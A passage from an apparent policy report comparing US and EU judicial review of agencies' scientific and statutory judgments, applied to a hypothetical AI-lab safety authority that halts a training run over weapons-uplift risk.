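In *State Farm* the justices found gaps in the agency's reasoning without rejecting its reading of the data. In *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC*, decided earlier the same year, a federal appeals court went further. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had banned a type of foam wall insulation because it gave off formaldehyde. The Commission estimated that the foam could cause up to 51 cancers per million people living with it. The court struck down the ban under the substantial evidence test, which it treated as somewhat stricter than the arbitrariness test.

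The court mainly objected that the Commission had drawn a precise estimate from imprecise data. The estimate depended on a single experiment, in which 103 of 240 rats that breathed a high dose of formaldehyde developed nasal cancers. The Commission fed that result into a statistical model to predict the risk at the far lower levels found in houses. Its measurements of those levels came largely from homes whose occupants had complained, which probably had more formaldehyde than most. A safety authority would make a similar mistake if it judged how often a model helps with weapons by reading only the conversations a monitor had flagged.

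The judges' statistical argument was weaker. To show the danger of relying on one study, they said the predicted risk would have changed drastically if 20 fewer rats had developed cancer. But chance would seldom cause so large a difference. If the experiment were repeated many times at the same underlying rate, about 95 per cent of the results would fall within 15 rats of 103. Extrapolating from high doses to low ones created much more doubt than the number of rats did. Bazelon feared errors like the one the judges made, although here the other flaws were serious enough to put the ban in doubt without the statistical argument.

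The Commission might have done better to find only that the foam posed a risk of unknown size. That finding would have been harder to attack as falsely precise, but the Commission would then have had to show that the law allowed a ban on that basis.

### Extreme deference on a cancer model

By contrast, chemical companies lost to EPA in a recent case on a similar subject, *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). EPA had tightened emission limits for chemical plants because it found that ethylene oxide, a gas used to make antifreeze and plastics, exposed some people living nearby to four times the cancer risk it usually accepts. Texas's environmental agency had used a model to estimate a risk about 3,000 times lower than EPA's estimate. Judge Garcia wrote for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit that courts owe an "extreme degree of deference" to EPA's evaluation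 of scientific data within its expertise, particularly its statistics and modelling.

Both models used data on workers who had sterilised equipment with the gas. EPA fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, so that risk rose steeply at low exposures and more slowly at high ones. Texas fitted a single shallow line. EPA chose its model using two calculated measures of fit and a visual check of how well each curve matched averages of the data at low exposures, which matter most to people living near a plant. The companies called the visual check "simply eyeballing" the data.

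Despite the talk of extreme deference, Garcia worked through each of the companies' technical objections. Texas had run a "reality check" and concluded that EPA's model predicted far more deaths from lymphoid cancer than had occurred among the workers. EPA replied that employed people are healthier than the general population, and that Texas had adjusted for this by 15 or 16 per cent when the data pointed to 22 to 28 per cent. The companies never addressed that reply in their briefs. Texas had also redrawn a graph to make its line fit better, but the new version implied that someone with no additional exposure faced double their normal risk.

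Under the deferential test, the judges needed only to find that EPA had a sensible answer to each criticism. They did not decide that EPA's model was right, and Garcia allowed that the Texas model "may have advantages". De novo review would have required them to choose between two estimates that differed by a factor of 3,000. EPA's process had also taken 18 years and included several rounds of review by its outside science advisers. A safety authority that halts a training run after a week will have much less analysis and outside review to show a court.

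An agency that changed its mind could receive the same deference. In March 2026 EPA proposed to reconsider its ethylene oxide limits for a different group of plants, those that use the gas for sterilising. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) argues that the proposal would be unlawful. If EPA departs from its earlier view, *State Farm* requires it to explain why.

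### Recent Supreme Court rulings

The Supreme Court has repeatedly called for restraint but has not always exercised it. Most of the recent disagreement is about whether an agency really answered an objection.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to block enforcement, while litigation continued, of a federal plan to control ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. EPA had rejected the plans of 23 states and proposed a single federal one, judging which controls were worth their cost on the assumption that all 23 would take part. Commenters asked what would happen if some dropped out, and courts later put several of the rejections on hold. *Summer 2025 Update Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2025) explains that EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states. The Court reasoned that the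 clause showed EPA knew about the problem but did not explain why the same limits still made sense with fewer states.

Justice Barrett, writing for the dissenters, argued that the number of states probably made no difference, because EPA had set its limits using nationwide data on each industry. The majority answered that the government had forfeited that argument by not making it. If Barrett was right about the method, the Court stopped a sound plan because EPA had omitted a short explanation. An authority that wants its orders to survive this kind of review will write long decisions and spend time answering objections it considers unimportant.

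The Court was more forgiving of the agency in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavoured e-cigarettes. Companies needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep selling them, and the agency received applications for more than 6.5 million products. Hickman and colleagues reprint Justice Alito's account of the FDA's shifting advice. In 2018 and 2019 the FDA told companies that it did not require particular kinds of studies. In July 2021, after the companies had applied, an internal memorandum described the lack of a randomised trial or a long-term study of users as a "fatal flaw". The agency softened this position in an August memorandum, which it withdrew eight days later. It then rejected the companies' sweet-flavoured products because the applications lacked strong evidence that these products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured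 ones did.

The companies said the FDA had changed the rules after they applied. Courts assess such a complaint by asking whether the agency changed its position and, if so, whether it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons. The justices unanimously found the rejections consistent enough with the earlier advice. The FDA had never promised to accept weak evidence. But it had told companies to submit plans for keeping the products away from children, and then declined to read the plans "for the sake of efficiency". The Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake was harmless. AI laboratories revise their tests every few months, so project teams are likely to make the same complaint.

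*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages on a proposed railway in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the report for covering too little of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, with three justices relying on narrower grounds. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a court decides for itself what the law means by a "detailed" report, while the agency decides which details are worth including. According to Bolinder, the Court summed up how judges should treat such reports in one word, "Deference". *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes, did not end deference on which details to include.

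### Gentler review or a hard look?

Bolinder wants courts to apply the arbitrariness test more gently than the majority did in *State Farm*, and to overturn only decisions that are irrational, unexplained or malicious. On this view, the majority was right about the airbags but wrong about the detachable belts, because the agency had given a reason for its decision on the belts and the judges just thought it was weak. Bolinder imagines an agency that orders coal plants to install devices costing $250 million per smokestack when the industry says cheaper ones would be enough. If the agency ignores the comments or dismisses them in a sentence, it should lose. If it discusses the evidence and keeps its choice, a court should intervene only if that choice has no rational connection to the problem. Bolinder argues that a judge who goes further is making policy, and cites research suggesting that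 judges' political leanings affect their votes in such cases.

Hammond also wants judges to defer to expertise, but only after a hard look. Hammond argues that many lawsuits attacking an agency's science are really about its policy, and that a judge can separate the two by asking why the agency preferred one study to another. A judge who describes the dispute in ordinary language also lets legislators and the public follow it. Hammond cites a study of air pollution standards which found that judges also helped by pressing EPA to set out clear criteria for its decisions, then using those criteria to review its work. Hammond considers the "most deferential" approach of *Baltimore Gas* unjustified, and points out that most lower courts that quote it still examine the evidence. *Huntsman*, decided a few months after Hammond wrote, fits that description.

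Bolinder and Hammond would probably agree about *Huntsman*, where EPA answered every objection. They disagree about explanations with gaps. If the laboratory's safety authority had dismissed the textbook objection by writing that textbooks are hard for beginners to use, Bolinder's panel would probably have accepted that. Hammond's would have asked whether anything in the trial supported the claim, and sent the case back if nothing did. That may seem a lot of trouble if the stakes are one idle training run, but the authority will rely on the same assumption in its next finding, and it has little reason to test that assumption if the panel never does.

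Hammond's example of bad review is a 2023 D.C. Circuit decision that rejected a precautionary finding. The National Marine Fisheries Service had restricted lobster fishing to protect endangered right whales, and had used pessimistic assumptions to fill gaps in its data on how many whales died in fishing gear. The court threw out the Service's analysis because the law required the best available science and did not mention giving whales the benefit of the doubt. It said the Service had to disregard any harm for which it could not make a reasoned prediction. Hammond objects that Congress leaves gaps in the data to the agency's expertise, and that courts have long accepted protective assumptions, as in the case about leaded petrol.

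The two cases are easier to reconcile than Hammond's criticism implies. The law on petrol referred to danger, while the rules on whales referred to effects that were "reasonably certain to occur". In both cases, judges decided how much doubt the law tolerated without deferring to scientists on that question. A laboratory that wants a finding of "cannot rule out" to be enough for a halt should say so in its rules, because an appeal panel may not infer it.

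### Leaving a flawed order in force

To "vacate" an order is to cancel it. When a US court vacates a regulation, it normally does so for everyone, not only for those who sued. Courts sometimes use a milder remedy, *remand without vacatur*, where the agency must redo its decision but the flawed order stays in force in the meantime.

The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test for whether to cancel a flawed agency order or leave it in place while the agency corrects it in *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993). Judges consider how serious the flaw is, and so how likely the agency is to reach the same result after correcting it, and how much disruption would follow if they cancelled the order and the agency then restored it. A missing explanation that the agency can easily supply favours leaving the order in place, while a finding with no evidence behind it favours cancelling the order.

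A challenge to EPA's ozone limits shows why the option is useful. The D.C. Circuit (2013) rejected every challenge except one to the "secondary" standard, which protects things other than human health, such as crops and forests. The court told EPA to reconsider that standard but left it in force. Some challengers thought the standard too weak, and cancelling it would have left crops with less protection while EPA worked on a better one. Hammond cites a 2022 case in which the same court found part of the environmental analysis for a gas pipeline arbitrary but let the approval stand.

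Critics reply that under section 706 a court "shall" set aside an arbitrary action, which seems to leave the court no choice. They also worry about delay, since an agency whose order is still in force has little reason to hurry. A court can reduce that problem by setting a deadline.

In the laboratory's case, suppose the panel sends the halt back to the authority because the authority did not answer the textbook objection. If the panel also cancels the halt, the model may gain the dangerous ability before the authority can act again. If it leaves the halt in place, the project team loses some weeks of computing time. A deadline of two or three weeks, after which the halt lapses, would limit that loss. If the authority had instead cleared the model and a biologist had won the appeal, leaving the clearance in force would let training continue, so the panel would have to suspend it to get the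 same protection.

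## What did the end of Chevron deference change for technical judgments?

The disputes over cancer models and seat belts were mostly about facts and predictions. Agencies also have to interpret the statutes that give them their powers, and for forty years US courts deferred to those interpretations too.

Chevron deference came from *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). Congress had required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of air pollution, without specifying whether a source was one piece of equipment or a whole factory. EPA let states count the whole factory, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this reading with a two-step test. If Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue", courts followed the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they accepted any reasonable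 reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) counts more than 18,000 court decisions that cited *Chevron*.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2024

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the test in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service had required some of the boats to carry an observer and pay up to $710 a day for one. Congress had not made clear whether the agency could make them pay, and two appeals courts had sided with the agency under *Chevron*.

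Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's fact-finding and policy choices, but none for reviewing its reading of a statute. Roberts concluded that judges must read statutes for themselves, and that even an unclear statute has a best reading, with any other reading "not permissible".

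Courts' review of agencies' factual findings did not change. Later in 2024, the D.C. Circuit still gave EPA's cancer estimates extreme deference. Roberts also left earlier rulings in force, including Chevron's own ruling on factories.

Judges may still learn from an agency's reading. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and how consistent it has been. These factors give the reading "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". When a judge finds the agency's reading reasonable but the challenger's slightly better, the agency now wins only if its explanation changes the judge's mind, whereas under *Chevron* it would have won anyway.

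Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency. Congress may tell an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or it may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them, as in the hard-look cases. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, point out that this resembles the second step of *Chevron*, applied to fewer statutes.

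### When is a chain of amino acids a protein?

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that judges would now have to answer questions they did not understand. For example, the FDA regulates "biological products", which Congress defined to include any "protein". Proteins are chains of amino acids, but someone has to decide whether every such chain counts or only those whose amino acids come in a specific, defined order. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident answering that question, but thought the FDA probably had scores of scientists who could.

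The example shows why law and fact are hard to separate. Chemists could agree on everything about a particular molecule and still disagree about whether it is a protein in the sense Congress meant, so the question is one of law. But a judge can't answer it sensibly without knowing some chemistry, namely how a defined order affects a molecule's behavior.

Roberts replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutes. The parties and outside groups explain the science in their briefs. The judge also has the agency's view, which may be especially informative where it depends on facts within the agency's expertise. If Congress dislikes the result, it can change the statute.

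This is a good answer to the complaint that judges don't know enough chemistry, but a weaker one to Kagan's other point, that some statutes have no single best meaning. Congress once ordered officials to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon and achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Legal reasoning can't determine how many quiet hours a day that requires. Under Roberts's opinion, the agency may choose the number only if a court decides that Congress delegated the choice. Much therefore depends on how readily judges find delegations, and Roberts gave examples of delegations but no test for identifying them.

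### Whether agreed facts meet the legal standard

After a court has settled what a word means and the agency has found the facts, someone must still decide whether those facts fit the word. Lawyers call this a *mixed question* of law and fact. In the 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on mixed questions, for example when the National Labor Relations Board decided that newsboys were "employees". The Court did not defer in a similar case about whether a warehouse was a "public utility". Roberts described both cases in *Loper Bright* but did not lay down a rule for future cases.

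The U.S. Supreme Court considered deference again in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided in March 2026. Douglas Urias-Orellana, who was seeking asylum, had testified that a hitman in El Salvador shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. An immigration judge believed him but ruled that what he described did not amount to "persecution". Under the regional appeals court's precedents, death threats counted only if they were "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm". The family argued that, because the facts were agreed, federal judges should decide afresh whether those facts met that standard.

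The Court unanimously disagreed. Under the immigration statute, courts must accept an agency's findings of fact unless the evidence would force every reasonable decision-maker to disagree. The family pointed out that this provision covers only findings of fact. Justice Jackson answered that in 1992 the Court had applied a similar provision to the whole decision about persecution, including whether the facts met the legal standard. When Congress rewrote the law in 1996, it used nearly the same words as that ruling, and most of its other changes that year restricted the courts further.

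Jackson limited the decision in two footnotes. In one, she noted that the family had not challenged the legal standard itself, and that the government agreed courts would review such a challenge de novo. In the other, she explained that *Loper Bright* does not apply where a statute mandates deferential review. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to mixed questions under statutes that do not mandate deference. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* makes the same point.

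The justices remained deferential in some areas after ending *Chevron*. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) criticises three further immigration rulings from the end of that term for giving the executive "extraordinary deference", and describes *Urias-Orellana* as a forerunner of them.

### A statute on "material" risk

Suppose Congress lets a federal agency block the release of any AI model that poses a "material risk of catastrophe", but does not define "material". The agency runs a trial like the invented laboratory's and blocks a model. If the developer sues, the parts of the threshold finding would probably divide as follows.

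| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What do "material" and "catastrophe" mean? | The court, helped by the agency's view if it is persuasive |
| How sure must the agency be? | The court, unless Congress left this to the agency |
| What did the trial show? | The agency, if the evidence supports its answer |
| What does the trial imply about real attacks? | The agency, if it explains its reasoning |
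| Is that danger a "material" risk? | Unsettled |

A court would therefore review the project team's two objections under different standards. It would defer to the agency on whether the tasks were too easy, but it would decide for itself whether "risk" means the total danger or only the danger the model adds beyond what a textbook already poses.

A court could reject the agency's order without disputing any of its science. Suppose everyone accepts that releasing the model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. The agency considers any added chance above 1 in 10,000 "material", while the developer argues for a threshold of 1 in 100. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have won if the court found the word ambiguous and the agency's threshold reasonable. Now the court decides what "material" means, and if it prefers the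 developer's threshold, it sets aside the order.

Judges would probably avoid defining a "material" risk by a number. If they held only that it is one serious enough to concern a prudent regulator, whether a 1 in 1,000 risk qualifies would become a mixed question of law and fact, and a deferential court would leave most of the decision to the agency. A more detailed legal standard would leave the agency less to decide. A developer with weak evidence should therefore challenge the agency's definition, which the family in *Urias-Orellana* did not do.

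The agency could argue that "material" is a flexible word, like "reasonable", and so delegates the choice to the agency. It might win, but Goodwin and Holm list several terms, including "crime of child abuse", that courts could arguably have treated as delegations but did not.

### How drafting moves the line

Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty when it writes the statute. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts cited a nuclear safety law under which companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by regulations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "shall promulgate". An AI statute could likewise direct an agency to define a term by regulation.

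| Wording | Likely effect in court |
|---|---|
| "poses a material risk of catastrophe" | Judges choose the best meaning of "material" |
| "... as defined by regulations the agency shall issue" | The agency sets the meaning, within limits judges find in the statute |
| "... in the judgment of the agency" | Judges check the agency's reasoning and the limits of its power |
| Findings "conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator" would have to disagree | Judges probably also defer on whether the facts meet the standard |
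| "trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" | Congress has drawn the line, and the parties can argue only about the count |

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses a case about motors to show the risk of leaving an express delegation out of a statute. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the term ambiguous and deferred to the department under *Chevron*. Today, a court would choose the better of the two definitions itself, unless it found an implied delegation.

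Numerical definitions reduce arguments about meaning, but they go out of date. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit, and officials had to raise it repeatedly. A limit on training computation can instead become too high, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. California's legislators tried to prevent this in an early version of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In addition to models above a computation limit, that version covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. That wording would have lasted longer, but it would have brought back arguments about meaning.

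Congress could instead set a numerical threshold for the danger, for example by covering any model that at least doubles beginners' success at a listed set of laboratory tasks. Whether a model met the threshold would be mainly a question of fact, and courts defer to agencies on such questions. Judges would still decide who counts as a beginner, and Congress would have to trust that the tasks predict real attacks.

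A very broad delegation carries its own legal risk, because under the *major questions doctrine* courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that a system of government approval for AI models would raise this problem, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They advise Congress to authorise the most important powers explicitly, such as restricting the open release of a model. A careful drafter would therefore state explicitly what the agency may stop but let it choose how to measure danger. Even with that flexibility, an agency usually needs several months to several years to change a regulation, unless Congress shortens the procedure.

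A private laboratory can choose its own arrangement, because the Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies. It could let its safety authority define the terms of each threshold, as long as the authority does so before any model is tested. The appeal panel would then apply those definitions and decide for itself anything they left open. This would use the biologists' knowledge without letting the authority widen its own powers during a dispute. Roberts thought deference least appropriate on questions about the extent of an agency's own power, and the same concern applies to a laboratory.

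### What courts have done since 2024

Goodwin and Holm studied 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Courts accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them, or 57 per cent. For comparison, Goodwin and Holm cite a 2017 study in which agencies won 77 per cent of cases under *Chevron* and 56 per cent under *Skidmore*.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
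|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* still applied | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |

The 89 per cent probably exaggerates the benefit of express delegation, because a judge who finds that Congress gave an agency discretion has already accepted much of the agency's case, and one who calls a statute unambiguous may have done so after deciding that the agency was wrong. The fall from 77 per cent is also hard to interpret, because challengers may now bring cases they once thought hopeless. Courts applied the *Skidmore* factors in 15 of the last 49 cases and accepted the agency's reading in eight of those 15. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent, so the sample cannot show whether *Skidmore* helps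 agencies. Courts also struck down a few rules for other reasons even though they accepted the agency's reading.

Craig measured how agencies' decisions fared in court in the first six months after *Loper Bright*. The sample included every federal appeals court decision that cited the case, plus the trial court decisions that discussed it seriously. Of 37 decisions on direct challenges to new rules, 31 (84 per cent) blocked, cancelled or sent back the rule. Agency orders, which apply the law to a particular case, did much better, with courts upholding 54 (71 per cent) and rejecting 22 at least in part.

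The 84 per cent does not measure the effect of *Loper Bright*. Several decisions could concern the same rule, and at least six of those that paused a rule involved protections for gender identity in education or healthcare. Many of the decisions were preliminary, and Craig thinks that courts would have overturned many of the rules anyway. The gap between rules and orders is more informative. Craig suggests that orders mostly carry out a statute day to day, while new rules often take it in a new direction. If the pattern holds for AI, a regulation defining "material risk" would be more vulnerable than an order blocking one model, although the first such order would also be new.

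The end of *Chevron* deference has disrupted healthcare, where agencies constantly make technical judgments, less than many people predicted. Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen (2026), in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, searched two legal databases for every court opinion and filing that cited *Loper Bright* in its first year. They found more than 4,000 citations, but only a few hundred were in litigation involving a federal health agency. Most courts that cited the decision did so in passing or stated that it made no difference. One possible reason is that courts expected the change, since the Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016. Another is that the Trump administration stopped defending some of the challenged rules. The FDA, for instance, did not appeal when a court ruled that the agency lacked authority over tests that laboratories develop for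 their own use.

Studies of court cases also miss any rule that an agency never wrote because it expected to lose in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that agencies may now regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits. For AI, this effect could be larger than the effect on court decisions, because an agency would have to write most of its rules from scratch.

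## What counts as a manifest error in the EU courts?

EU judges have long interpreted legislation for themselves and deferred to regulators on complex technical and economic judgments, which is roughly the division *Loper Bright* now requires in the United States. They annul such a judgment only for misuse of powers, factual mistakes or a *manifest error of assessment*, which means that the challenger's evidence makes the regulator's conclusion implausible. Most challenges to EU regulators begin in the General Court, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. These courts would also hear a developer's challenge to a European Commission decision under the EU's AI Act.

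The word "manifest" is a little misleading, because the error need not be obvious. In the most instructive recent case, the judges found the error only by working through a calculation of how much space dust takes up in a rat's lung, and the two courts then disagreed about exactly what the error was.

### Why the judges don't redo the science

In *Upjohn* (1999), a drug company had lost its British licence for Halcion, a sleeping pill that regulators had come to consider unsafe. The company wanted a court to reweigh the scientific evidence and decide for itself whether the regulators were right. An English court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required such a review.

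The Court of Justice saw no reason to demand more of national judges than of the EU's own judges. When an EU authority makes a complex assessment, the EU's judges check whether it got its facts and law right, whether it made a manifest error or misused its powers, and whether it clearly went beyond its discretion. They do not replace its assessment with their own.

One reason for this restraint is that judges lack scientific expertise. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general (an adviser who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules), as writing that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". The other reason, which would apply even to a judge trained in toxicology, is that EU legislation gives the job of assessing risks to the Commission and its agencies. This limits courts but not every appeal body. Boards of appeal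 inside EU agencies, which have technical members, must review decisions more closely, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a dispute over the Aquind electricity cable.

### Careful examination and sound evidence

The Court of Justice has made the manifest error test stricter by examining how authorities reach their conclusions. A test that covered only absurd conclusions would give challengers little protection.

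In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts, whose advice it always followed, and refused. The Court found nothing to show that the experts knew enough chemistry, biology or geography to compare the microscopes for the university's purposes, or that they had asked anyone who did. It struck down the refusal without comparing the microscopes itself. The Court reasoned that procedural duties matter more when an authority has more discretion. The authority must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons.

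In the invented laboratory case, a panel could apply this rule without reading any transcripts. The finding rests on a trial with 30 beginners in each group. If nobody at the safety authority understood the statistics of small samples, and nobody had consulted a statistician, the panel could cancel the halt for that reason. An authority can satisfy the rule by taking outside advice, so it is less harsh than it sounds for a field with few experts.

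In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice listed the qualities that judges must look for in the evidence. The Commission had blocked Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its hold over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines as they switched to plastic. The General Court found the prediction poorly supported. For instance, the Commission had cited three market reports to show that this kind of plastic would spread to milk, but only one covered milk, and it forecast little growth. The Commission complained on appeal that the General Court had taken over its job, but the Court of Justice disagreed.

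| The evidence must be | What a panel might ask about the laboratory's trial |
|---|---|
| Factually accurate | Did 12 of 30 beginners really succeed, or did the graders pass some by mistake? |
| Reliable | Would other graders have given the same marks? |
| Consistent | Do the transcripts point the same way as the success rates? |
| Complete | Did the authority have any evidence of what beginners can do with a textbook? |
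| Able to support the conclusion | Is success at these tasks good evidence of an ability to make a weapon? |

The last check comes closest to redoing the assessment. The Court thought it especially necessary for predictions like the Commission's, which depended on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. That is almost the reverse of *Baltimore Gas*, where the US Supreme Court wanted judges to defer most on predictions at the frontiers of science. The two rulings are easier to reconcile in practice, because the judges in *Tetra Laval* wanted better evidence for a speculative forecast without making their own.

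### Acting before the danger is proved

These checks don't prevent an authority from acting on incomplete evidence, as *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows. Farmers were adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the Council, where the EU's national governments meet, banned this use. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to bacteria that infect people, which would make related medicines less effective. Nobody had proved that this was happening. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

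The General Court upheld the ban. It held that an authority may act before scientists have established that a danger is real or how serious it is, but not on conjecture alone. The authority must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and the data available at the time must adequately support the feared risk. The court added that an authority may not insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product carries none.

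"Adequate support" is a lenient standard of proof, and combining it with manifest-error review makes a decision hard to challenge. Suppose the laboratory's rules allow a halt whenever the authority cannot rule out that the model doubles beginners' success. Even if the graders wrongly passed three of the twelve successful beginners, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would still reach about 4.7. The project team would struggle to show that the finding was implausible, and would do better to look for something the authority had overlooked.

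The General Court also held that the Council was free to disagree with its own committee, because scientists on a committee are neither elected nor politically responsible. But an institution that departs from such an opinion must give reasons at least as strong scientifically as the opinion. It can ask the committee for a further opinion or rely on other evidence of comparable weight. In this case, the EU institutions had accepted much of the committee's account of the science but drawn a different conclusion, supported by reports from other national and international bodies.

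A laboratory could adopt the same rule. OpenAI's leadership, for example, would need evidence as good as the Safety Advisory Group's to reject the group's recommendations, whether it wanted to be stricter or more relaxed.

### Clumps of dust in a rat's lung

The litigation over titanium dioxide shows how far judges may go. In 2016 France proposed classifying this white pigment, which is used in paint, plastics, medicines and toys, as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred the weaker label of suspected carcinogen, and the Commission adopted that label for powders in which at least 1 per cent of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across. The committee reached its opinion by consensus, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). The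 Commission added a note that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

The committee relied heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed the powder developed lung tumours. If the rats' lungs had been so full that they had almost stopped clearing dust, the tumours would be weak evidence about titanium dioxide, because other dusts might have the same effect at such a dose. The committee therefore used the Morrow calculation to estimate how overloaded the lungs were. The result depends on the volume of the dust, which is its mass divided by its density.

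The committee used the standard density for single particles. But very small particles clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than the particles themselves, so the same weight takes up more room. The committee therefore calculated too low a volume.

An example with invented figures shows why the density mattered. Suppose a rat's lungs hold 40 milligrams of dust, and toxicologists consider a study unusable if the dust takes up more than 15 cubic millimetres. If the dust's density is 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, it takes up 10 cubic millimetres and the study is usable, but if the density is 2, it takes up 20 and the study is unusable. In the real case, according to Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm on the industry's side, using the correct density put the evidence over the committee's own limit for overload.

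The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found that the committee had not taken account of the clumping or the clumps' lower density, which made its view of the overload implausible. The Commission had made the same error by adopting the committee's opinion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) also describes a separate ground for annulment. The law covers only substances with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, and the General Court thought the hazard came from the size, form and quantity of the particles.

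France and the Commission appealed, and Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to side with them. In her view, the committee had known about the clumping and chosen the standard density anyway, and the General Court simply disagreed with that choice. She admitted the committee had not explained its choice clearly, but did not think this proved it had overlooked anything. She thought judges could still step in if the choice was "scientifically impossible".

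In August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed with part of this but still upheld the annulment. The General Court had gone too far by deciding whether the density was appropriate, a question that "required that a scientific assessment be carried out", according to a footnote in the Court's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). But the committee had to be able to show that it had actually exercised its discretion by considering all the relevant factors. Kila quotes the Court's finding that the committee's opinion contained nothing to show that it had considered clumping when it chose the standard value. Scientific uncertainty about clumping did not excuse the omission.

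A court may therefore annul a finding because the experts never considered clumping, but not because the judges would have chosen a lower density. This distinction is not sharp, because an omission matters only if the omitted factor is relevant, and deciding that clumping is relevant is itself a small scientific judgment. It is also debatable how far the General Court overstepped, since it had described the error largely as an omission, in terms close to those that the Court of Justice approved.

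Even so, the distinction makes sense. The judges needed little science to see the direction of the error, because a clump is always less dense than its particles, but they were not equipped to determine the size of the error. In the invented example, the study becomes unusable only if the clumps have a density below about 2.7, and how tightly dust packs inside a living lung is a question for toxicologists. A panel reviewing GPT-6 Astra's score for tacit laboratory knowledge could likewise see that counting refusals as correct answers can only raise the score, but it should leave the size of any correction to people who understand the test.

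Ćapeta had also argued that no single study could be "decisive" when the law requires the committee to weigh all the evidence together. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the committee could give some evidence more weight, and that the Morrow calculation had played a decisive role in the committee's acceptance of the Heinrich study. So if an authority bases a threshold finding on several tests but treats one trial as crucial in its written decision, an omission in that trial can invalidate the whole finding, even when the other tests support it. The authority would be wise to state whether it would have reached the same conclusion without that trial.

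The Court did not decide what "intrinsic property" means, because the annulment stood without that ground. It also did not address Ćapeta's test of scientific impossibility, so it remains unclear how wrong a properly explained density would have to be before a court could reject it. Kila, who writes from the industry's point of view, objects that almost nobody could prove a choice scientifically impossible. The objection would be equally valid from a public-health group trying to overturn a finding of safety.

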